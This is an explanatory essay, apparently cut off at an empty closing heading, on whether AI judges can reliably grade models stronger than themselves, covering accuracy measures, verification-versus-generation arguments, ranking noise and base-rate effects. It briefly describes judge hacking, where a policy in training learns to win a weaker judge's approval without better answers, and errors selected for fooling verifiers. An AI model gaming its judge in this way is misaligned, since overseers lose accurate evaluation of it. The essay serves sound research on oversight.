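# AI judges of models stronger than themselves

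## What an AI judge is and what it means for a model to be stronger than its judge

An AI judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades or compares the outputs of another AI model, called the policy. The term "policy" comes from AI training, but it also applies to a model that is only being tested. Developers use AI judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it took about 200 person-hours to check by hand the feedback that five models gave on 366 faulty student programs.

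A weaker judge is one less capable than the policy. New models appear every few weeks, so a judge that was the best model available when chosen can soon be grading stronger models. People disagree about how accurate its verdicts then remain, partly because they mean different things by "weaker" and "accurate".

### How a judge works

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to evaluate, C is the context (mostly a prompt with instructions and criteria), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. So a judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate something. Its output can be a score, such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two candidates or, more rarely, a selection from a longer list.

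In absolute scoring, the judge sees one output and scores it or marks it right or wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution and asks: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The judge's relative preference for "Yes" over "No" gives a number between 0 and 1, which carries more information than the one-word answer. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

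*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out drawbacks of both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Absolute scoring needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift with a different judge.

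With either method, the judge may also see a reference answer, which is a correct answer to compare with the policy's. The judge then mostly has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, which a model can often do even for a problem it could never solve. Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out for itself whether the solution is right. A list of criteria can help in a similar way. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs a benchmark called GDP.pdf on questions about long professional documents. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge receives the task, the policy's answer and a single criterion to check, but never sees the document.

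### What people use judges for

Judges have three main uses. One is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses the model GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether each answer is correct on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions with free-form answers.

AI judges are also used to rank models against each other. GDPval-AA consists of 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. A judge drawn from a panel of three compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. The wins and losses are then converted statistically into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In one recent version of the rankings, Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857, each with a margin of error of about 25 points, so the gap between them is too small to rank one above the other with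 confidence.

The remaining use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely.

No judge is needed where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a unit test, but many other tasks have no such program. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of code that should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. They add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. If they are right, training will use weaker judges by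 design. A judge's mistakes also do more harm in training. A wrong verdict on a benchmark changes a score by a fraction of a point, but the model being trained learns from wrong verdicts and may come to win more of the judge's approval without giving better answers, which researchers call judge hacking.

### Stronger in what sense

A policy can be stronger than its judge in at least three senses. It can have a higher solve rate (the share of problems a model answers correctly on its own) on the task. It can have higher general capability, which researchers estimate from broad benchmarks or, more crudely, from size and release date. Or it can solve the particular item the judge is evaluating when the judge cannot.

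A model can be much smaller than another and still be about as capable. In one of Wang's experiments, the judge had 0.39 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) as the policy. Yet it solved 58.5% of 200 grade-school maths problems and the policy solved 61%, a difference of five problems. It also did no worse at judging than a judge as large as the policy. Wang measured how often each judge gave a right answer a higher mark than a wrong one, where guessing would yield 0.5. The small judge scored 0.702 and the larger one 0.677. Wang computed no margin of error for that difference, so it doesn't establish that the small judge was better, but the results give no sign that its size held it back.

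Training also affects how well a model judges. On *JudgeBench* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge scored 62%, while the model it started from scored 41%. Judging ability also varies by subject. The best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) gave the correct verdict on 92–97% of maths items but on only 76–80% of items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so a judge can be good enough for one task and not for another. High general capability doesn't guarantee good judging either. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had strong models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, mark mathematical reasoning by people. Two human graders gave exactly the same mark 82% of the time, and the models' marks differed from the human marks considerably more than the human marks differed from each other.

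Is a model that is better at answering also better at judging, then? The literature conflicts, according to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), which cites one study that found a strong correlation and another that argued the two skills need not go together. Both studies compared averages over whole datasets. But a judge passes verdicts on single items, and averages say little about those. Suppose two models each solve 60% of a set of problems and their failures fall independently. The policy then solves an item that the judge fails 24% of the time, although neither model is stronger overall. (Real models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the true figure would be lower.)

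Even a judge that can solve an item may misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. In a small test with ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given its own earlier solution as a reference answer.

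A claim that the judge was weaker is hard to interpret unless the study specifies the measure. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, the judge is one of the strongest models of the previous half-year and the policies are newer. The judge is therefore weaker by release date. This fairly describes how people use judges in practice, but it doesn't show how many of the items the judge could have solved.

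### How to measure a judge's accuracy

To check a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with the ground truth: the correct verdict, which they get from an answer key, from a program that tests the answer, or from experts. Four measures matter for absolute scoring:

- The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.
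- Agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth.
- Balanced agreement is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

Take a policy that is right on 90% of items, and a judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
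| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge gets 855 + 40 = 895 verdicts right, so agreement is 89.5%. But it misses 60 of the 100 errors, and of the 85 answers it rejects, more than half are right. Balanced agreement, (95% + 40%) / 2 = 67.5%, gives a better idea of how well it judges. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would reach 90% agreement, slightly more than this one, but its balanced agreement would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

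Real judges can be worse than the invented one. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on student programs, and most of them accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid would still agree with the experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

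Another defect of agreement is that it can rise as the policy improves, even if the judge stays the same. With the judge in the example, agreement is 67.5% when the policy is right half the time and about 94.5% when it is right 99% of the time. The judge appears to get better only because the policy makes fewer errors for it to miss. Balanced agreement is 67.5% in both cases.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what this does to a benchmark. If s is the policy's true score, the judge reports

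reported score = TPR × s + (1 − TNR) × (1 − s),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. In the example that is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 91.5%. The judge bias, meaning the score a judge gives minus the true score, is only 1.5 points. The damage shows when there are two policies to compare. A rival with a true score of 80% gets 88%, so a real lead of ten points shrinks to 3.5. In general the judge multiplies every difference by TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.35, which is the same information as balanced agreement on another scale. For pairwise judging the problem mostly goes away, because the better answer can be on either side and neither verdict is rare. Plain agreement will do there, with 50% as the score for guessing.

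This arithmetic assumes that the judge has the same two rates for every policy. Jain and colleagues make the same assumption in a method for correcting judges' scores, and call it a strong one. The main question is whether stronger policies make errors that are harder to spot. If they do, the judge's true negative rate will drop as policies improve, and a judge validated on last year's models will be less accurate on this year's.

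### How the order reversed

When AI judges first became common, the judge was usually the strongest model available. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to maths, and had GPT-4 compare the answers of six models. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 86.4, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 47.0 for LLaMA-13B. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did much to make AI judges accepted. But GPT-4's agreement with the experts depended on the gap between the models being compared, and fell from close to 100% when one was far better to about 70% when they were closely matched. The ground truth was also less definite than an answer key, because it consisted of the experts' preferences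 between answers to mostly open-ended questions.

A judge in use stays the same while the models it grades improve. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, graded Humanity's Last Exam for Artificial Analysis until August 2026, by which time Claude Opus 5 led the company's overall index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it and two other old graders with GPT-5.6 Luna, most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed on top. This is only partly reassuring, because the index averages several tests, which dilutes a change in any one of them, and an old grader that is given the correct answer has an easier job than one that isn't. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges are no longer reliably more competent than the models they grade, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh,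 Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as useful for only a limited time.

A judge weaker than the policy is hard to study directly, because researchers need to know when the judge is wrong, and if the policy is the best model available, no better model can check the judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, addressed the related problem of how people can supervise systems that outperform them. They used a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the result at the end. They also allowed researchers to choose tasks with existing answer labels and use the labels in place of the experts. The same design can test an AI judge if a weak model replaces the non-experts. The researchers hide the answer key from the judge,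 then use it to count the judge's mistakes.

This is why so much of the evidence comes from maths, code and multiple-choice exams, which have answer keys and so need judges least. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want judges for writing quality and open-ended research, but say they ran their experiments on competition maths because they could measure accuracy there. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest using a more powerful judge as a substitute for ground truth. This works in experiments on small models, but not for the strongest model in the world, because no stronger model is available to judge it.

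Researchers disagree about how well a judge works once the model it judges has become stronger. Some think a weaker judge can still work, because comparing answers is easier than producing them. Others respond that a model's own performance on a task is relevant to how well it can judge that task, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues, and pessimists conclude that judging fails when the judge is the weaker model. Still others accept that the judge is weak and want strong models to help it, for instance through debate, in which one model criticizes another's answer before the judge decides.

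## The case that weaker judges can keep up

People who think a weaker judge can still work give three reasons: checking an answer is often easier than producing one, ranking whole models requires less accuracy than grading every answer, and judges improve over time, as policies do.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Sudoku is a clear example of how checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Solving a puzzle can take many wrong guesses, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives a less clear-cut example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works.

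*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference between solving and judging to search. The solver has to find a good answer among a vast number of possibilities, while the judge only has to assess the answer it is given. In principle, anyone who can check answers can also solve the problem by proposing answers until one passes, but for a hard problem that could take impractically long. Whether a shortcut always exists is the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

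Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that the principle holds far outside mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a game that they play badly themselves, and shoppers can compare phones that they could never build. Leike's best example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. (The conference rejects most papers, so some of that agreement comes free. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time.)

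In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said only that checking is easier than producing for "a lot of tasks that we care about", and he was thinking of people supervising AI. The principle helps AI judges only if language models are also better at checking than at producing.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether models can recognize better work than they reliably produce. They trained five models of increasing capability to summarize one aspect of a text, say whether a summary has a flaw, and write a critique that points the flaw out. To compare the first two skills, they had each model pick whichever of two of its own summaries it rated less likely to be flawed, then checked whether the picked summaries were better than the model's average summary. The picked outputs were better than average on nearly every task,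 including artificial ones such as addition and logic puzzles, except where a model couldn't do the task at all.

Saunders and colleagues also had the models choose by critique, counting a summary as poor if the model could write a criticism of it that people accepted as valid and serious. For summaries, this worked less well than the model's plain verdict, and larger models did not close the gap. Saunders and colleagues infer that models can detect flaws that they don't describe in their critiques. But critiques worked better than verdicts for addition and a reading exam, so which method is better depends on the task.

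In the most encouraging result for judges that have to keep up, Saunders and colleagues found that as models improved, their ability to criticize their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty of finding flaws in those summaries. People found flaws in the best models' summaries about 20% less often than in the smallest model's. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

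A bigger problem with applying these results to weaker judges is that the judge and the policy were the same model. When the two are equally capable, the judge has an advantage because checking an answer is easier than producing one. A weaker judge needs that advantage to be larger than the capability gap, and we can't learn whether it is from a test with no gap. When Saunders and colleagues mixed model sizes, larger models wrote better critiques and also wrote summaries that were harder to critique, so a small critic had two disadvantages when critiquing a large model.

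*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses very hard maths problems that need full written solutions. Three models each marked their own solutions step by step, and people determined which steps were correct. The share of steps a model judged accurately was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly, and the paper suggests that judges may therefore not need to be as powerful as the models they check. This is a low bar, though, because a model could match the share it had written correctly by approving every step without reading it.

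A mathematical result supports one part of the optimists' case, that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model scoring answers by its own probabilities can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was negligible before training, it can stay negligible. The paper's example is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to find but easy to check. Experiments that give judges questions they cannot solve are needed to show how often current models can judge answers they couldn't produce.

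### Where checking is the harder job

Wei's essay also gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it.

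AI judges in particular have trouble checking facts, because without a search tool they can only compare a claim with what they already know. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study in which models were no better at verifying answers than at generating them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The paper suggests that this happened because those facts were so widely covered, and that models are better at verifying than generating elsewhere. It also cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at generating than verifying.

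Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program. But someone has to be able to write the key or the tests. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks which are accurate, easy to run and hard to exploit in training exist only in formal domains (proof checkers, running a program, the rules of a game), which don't need an AI judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges that in other domains a judge is an approximation, and that choosing answers with it raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

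The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, thinks the principle that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased choice of examples. For instance, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. According to Wentworth, people who have thought a lot about P versus NP think of problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to verify, so they have learned only that checking is easier among problems where checking is easy. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of a wider disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to this point. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything.

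The main reply in the comments on the first post is that a checker can reject unclear cases. If you ask for a program that stops and get one that nobody can understand, you can ask for a simpler one. People delegate this way all the time. Reviewers read papers they could not have written, and auditors catch fraud with far less effort than it took to commit. The counterargument is that this works because nobody expects reviewers or auditors to catch everything, and that it gets much harder when someone is trying to fool them. Leike makes a similar exception for code that can't be run safely and may contain a deliberately hidden flaw, because rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

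Rejecting every answer the judge cannot follow is less useful on a benchmark, where each answer needs a verdict. A judge that does this will have a high true negative rate but a lower true positive rate, and the strongest policies will lose marks for correct answers it cannot understand. False rejections are more tolerable in training. Leike would discard code that comes without evidence that it works, and accept that some of it was good.

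A participant in the same exchange also argues that finding a security hole in software is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. Another commenter objects that confirming known holes doesn't show that none remain. The idea that confirming is easier than finding matters most to people who want strong models to help the judge.

Leike, now at Anthropic, is still optimistic overall, but reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that a good part of a year's research brought little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks". These are difficult tasks without clear-cut answers, and they are where people most need judges. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason didn't help.

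### Ranking models and choosing answers

The second argument is that a weaker judge makes many mistakes, but they largely cancel out over a long test if they are random. Suppose policy A is right and policy B wrong on 20% of questions, and the reverse is true on 10%. A judge that picks the right answer on 60% of those questions will give A 16 votes and B 14, on average, for every hundred questions in the test. B will still come out ahead by chance about one time in eight with 1,000 questions, but almost never with 10,000.

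*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three sets of maths problems, using models that are now old. Eight models answered the problems, then acted as judges, comparing two answers at a time. For every pair of models, the larger judges, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, chose more answers from the one with the higher solve rate. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs.

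Some of those small judges were much weaker than the models they ranked. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B solved 21% of the problems, against 74% for Qwen 2.5 72B. When exactly one of two answers was right, it picked that answer 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. So a judge can be poor at single items and still get most rankings right. It helped that many of the pairs of models were far apart in ability, since solve rates on that set ranged from 7% to 74%.

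But the judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They usually chose correctly when the stronger model was right and the weaker one wrong, but when the weaker model was right, their accuracy was often below 20%. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 70B as judge picked the right answer 94.6% of the time when Qwen 2.5 14B was right and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but 14.5% of the time when Gemma was right and Llama's own answer was wrong. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70–75% of the judges' decisions from word choice or grammatical patterns alone, and suspect that the judges were partly responding to how better models write.

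This bias helps with ranking because it adds votes for the stronger model, but it also makes a correct ranking weak evidence that the judge followed the maths. If a weaker model learned to write like a stronger one, the same bias could work against the better model. Suppose the judge in the earlier example is right 60% of the time when A has the right answer and 90% of the time when B has it. B now wins by 17 votes to 13, and more questions only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Leaderboards with known true scores can test whether real judges favour the weaker model in this way once the models they judge become stronger than they are.

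Choosing the best of several answers to one question is a different task, because the judge's errors can't average out over many questions. In the experiments by Stephan and colleagues, picking the judge's preferred answer each time beat always using the better of the two models by less than a percentage point on average, even with the best judges. Having the judge answer the question too and taking a majority vote worked at least as well.

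*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's scores can correlate with reference scores across a whole dataset even if the judge can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best. This happens because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones, and a judge that detects only this difference will still produce correlated scores. The paper therefore also measures the correlation within each prompt and the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge recovers, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best answer.

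| Judge or task, and yardstick | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, against GPT-5.2's scores | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, against GPT-5.2's scores | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |
| GPT-5, against reference scores for chatbot answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Maths solutions, against the true answers | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |

The first two rows compare the judge with another model, so they measure agreement with a stronger judge, not accuracy. A mistake that both judges make counts as a success. The maths row uses ground truth, and the share recovered is still low. The third row is the main test, with 5,000 prompts and four answers to each. Those answers came from Llama models older than GPT-5, so a judge can have this trouble even when it isn't weaker than the models it judges.

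In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*'s simplified model of choosing among many answers, the share of the gain that a judge captures equals the correlation between its scores and true quality, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 captures about half. Three of the four rows are close to this rule of thumb when the correlation is measured within a prompt, but GPT-4.1-nano did far worse than the rule predicts.

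GPT-5 did poorly in the main test partly because it used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg had it compare the two answers directly, the share of the gain recovered rose from 21% to 61%. In a smaller test with four answers, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers one by one. Pooling judges can also help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many weak judges, giving the better ones more weight, and reports that this narrowed the gap between generating a correct answer and identifying it by 14.5% on average.

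The second argument therefore supports using weaker judges for leaderboards much more strongly than for training. Reinforcement learning depends on telling better attempts at a prompt from worse ones, and the within-prompt correlation measures that skill. Landesberg did no training, but expects a weak within-prompt signal to make learning noisier or slower.

### Last year's best model as this year's judge

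Judges also improve. A developer who replaces the judge whenever a better one appears never faces a large capability gap, because last year's best model only has to judge this year's, which can then judge the next. Leike's plan for making advanced AI safe also relies on small steps. People need to build an AI researcher about as good as they are, which they can still understand, and don't have to supervise a system far beyond them. That researcher's most urgent task will be to make its successor more trustworthy than itself.

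Weaker judges can keep up only if judging ability grows at least as fast as policies' mistakes become harder to spot. Saunders and colleagues' study of summaries is mildly encouraging. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the models producing them got stronger. When those models were strong, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than a model with 7 billion parameters. The direct test is to have each year's best model judge the next year's over several generations and see whether the judges' accuracy holds.

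The gap in ability between one release and the next also has to stay small. Leike expects the move to automated research to look continuous, which would give developers time to adapt their safeguards, but warns that capabilities may improve much faster as AI takes over more of the research. A judge one release behind could then be much less capable than the model it judges.

Finally, mistakes must not pass from one generation of models to the next. If last year's judge rewards a certain kind of error, this year's model may learn it and then fail to notice it when serving as next year's judge. One commenter on Leike's 2026 post argues that AI research differs in this way from human science, where independent groups make different mistakes and correct each other. Closely related models may all miss the same thing. Experiments that train a policy against a weaker judge can show whether such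 errors build up, if researchers have ground truth to compare with. Leike accepts that this gets harder once people no longer understand what models are doing, and compares it to improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

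## The case that judging fails when the judge falls behind

Pessimists think an AI judge loses most of its value once the policy becomes stronger than the judge. They argue that the judge lacks the answers, that it can't detect the mistakes a better policy still makes, and that its false alarms eventually outnumber the mistakes it catches. These three arguments have different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the other two.

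### When the judge doesn't know the answer

According to the knowledge argument, a judge's solve rate limits its accuracy when it has no reference answer, because it must then work out the answer itself and can do so only for some questions.

When a question has two possible answers, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own gives the correct verdict exactly when its own answer is right, so a judge that solves 80% of such questions gives the correct verdict on 80% of them. With more options, the judge can do somewhat better, because it correctly rejects the policy's answer when the two models give different wrong answers. But it still rejects every right answer that it failed to find itself.

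Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, state the first premise explicitly by considering tasks where "performing and judging the task are of similar difficulty". They prove that a judge no more accurate than the policy can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels needed to score it, and that a weaker judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, policy A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and policy B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks A wrong on the 5 extra questions and right on the 15 that A and the judge both got wrong, so A scores 95. By the same reasoning, B scores 85 and a perfect policy would score 80.

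Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that a more accurate classifier gets right most of the cases that a less accurate one gets right, though the overlap between real models isn't perfect.

*Variation in Verification*, which tested 15 models as judges, also offers evidence that judges work the way the argument supposes: they tended to write their own solution and compare it with the answer. On harder problems their solutions were more often wrong, and they rejected more correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judge errors in training, reports that they rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. However, only 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in the judge's own solution, so something else must explain many of the others.

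The best reply is to deny the first premise. Dorner and colleagues accept that their limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims are easy to detect because they contain arithmetic errors or contradict the evidence they cite, while others "require essentially the same expertise as generating the correct answer" to detect.

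So the knowledge argument is strong for a multiple-choice exam but much weaker for a long proof, because a judge can reject a proof that contradicts itself without knowing how to prove the theorem. Checking for contradictions only helps, though, while policies still make them.

### When only the hard-to-see errors are left

According to the selection argument, AI judges will stop working as the models they judge improve. Its premises are that some errors are easier to see than others, that improving models stop making the easily seen errors first, and that the judge doesn't improve enough to compensate.

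A judge might catch 90% of obvious errors but only 20% of subtle ones. If a weak policy makes 300 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, the judge catches 290 of the 400, a true negative rate of 72.5%. If a stronger policy makes 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, the judge catches 17 of the 50, or 34%. The judge's catch rate for each kind of error hasn't changed, but anyone who validated it on the weak policy would expect it to catch about twice as many of the strong policy's errors as it does.

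The main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification*. On maths problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model being judged had made at least one error, so both models' wrong solutions came from the same set of problems. The judge and Qwen3-32B are both Qwen models and may miss the same errors, but the pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas. The paper's explanation is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

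*Hard2Verify* offers less clear evidence for the same conclusion. A 72-billion-parameter model trained to check maths scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older test, and 37.3 on proofs by leading models. Weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. But the newer test had harder problems as well as stronger models writing the proofs, so either could explain the drop.

Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if a judge accepts it several times in a row. Han remarks that "surviving errors are precisely the ones selected for fooling the verifier". Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If its verdicts on the same wrong answer were independent, about 6 in every million answers that passed ten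 checks would be wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between verdicts, about 18,000 would be. Han recommends using a different kind of judge or outside tools rather than adding more checks, and says that a judge must be tested on the errors of the model it will judge.

Using another company's model as the judge may help less than hoped. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the answers of 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. It compared models of similar ability, so the result applies most directly to a judge that is only slightly weaker than the model it judges.

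*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy on one model can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Two judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind Qwen and the other put it 11.5 points behind.

| Judge | Balanced agreement on Gemma 3 (more accurate) | Balanced agreement on Qwen 2.5 (less accurate) |
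|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 55% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 76% |

Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates made things worse, and put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. This supports the warning about validating a judge on the wrong policy, but not necessarily the pessimists' explanation. A lead of under five points seems too small to change the mix of errors so much, and Gemma 4 31B is newer and larger than both policies, so falling behind probably wasn't its problem.

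The selection argument is an empirical claim, and it could be false for some tasks, because the errors a policy stops making first aren't necessarily the ones that are easy for its judge to catch. Some evidence also suggests that the exact choice of judge matters little. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* repeated its pairwise comparisons with each of the three strongest earlier models as judge. Switching judges changed the prediction error by a median of 0.30, while switching from pairwise judging to absolute scoring changed it by 0.78. But all three judges were among the best models of their time, so this result is only weak evidence about a judge that is far behind.

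### When false alarms outnumber real errors

The base-rate argument holds even if the judge is as good on strong policies as on weak ones. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, and it grades 2,000 answers from a policy that is right 60% of the time.

1. There are 1,200 right answers, and the judge rejects 5% of them, which is 60.
2. There are 800 wrong answers, and the judge rejects 60% of them, which is 480.
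3. That makes 540 rejections, of which 480, or 89%, are justified.

Now let the policy improve:

| Policy is right | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60 | 480 | 89% |
| 95% of the time | 95 | 60 | 39% |
| 99% of the time | 99 | 12 | 11% |

The judge is always 12 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (60% against 5%). But when the policy is right 95% of the time, right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so most rejections are mistakes. This happens whenever the policy is right more than about 92% of the time. To keep 89% of its rejections justified when the policy is right 95% of the time, the judge would have to reject fewer than 4 of every 1,000 right answers, instead of 50.

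False rejections do harm when people or systems act on them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) studies a system that rewrites any claim a detector flags. For claims about formation energy, a property of chemical compounds, only 28% of one detector's flags were justified. Rewriting a correct claim can make it wrong, and with enough false alarms these new errors cancel the benefit of fixing real ones.

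An expert human with the same detection and false alarm rates would do no better, because the arithmetic applies to any imperfect test. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies it to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In a group where 17.3% of defendants went on to commit a violent offence, 47% of those flagged as high risk did so. The paper projects that this 47% would fall to 8% if only 2% of all defendants committed one. People are also far from perfect at finding errors, as Leike says of bugs in code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. So the argument shows that every judge needs a lower false alarm rate as policies improve, not that AI judges are worse than other judges.

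In the example, the share of answers the judge accepts that are right also rises, from 78% when the policy is right 60% of the time to 98% when the policy is right 95% of the time. Most of this improvement comes from the policy, but it still helps anyone who only wants good answers.

Real judges don't keep the same two rates either. *Variation in Verification* found that as policies got stronger, the true positive rate rose towards 100% while the true negative rate fell. Suppose the policy gets 1,900 of 2,000 answers right (95%), and the judge accepts 99% of the right answers and rejects 17% of the wrong ones. It then rejects 19 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are justified, up from 39%. But it misses 83 of the 100 errors instead of 40. The selection argument therefore still applies to a judge that raises few false alarms because it rejects almost nothing, even though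 the base-rate argument does not.

### When nobody can check the judge

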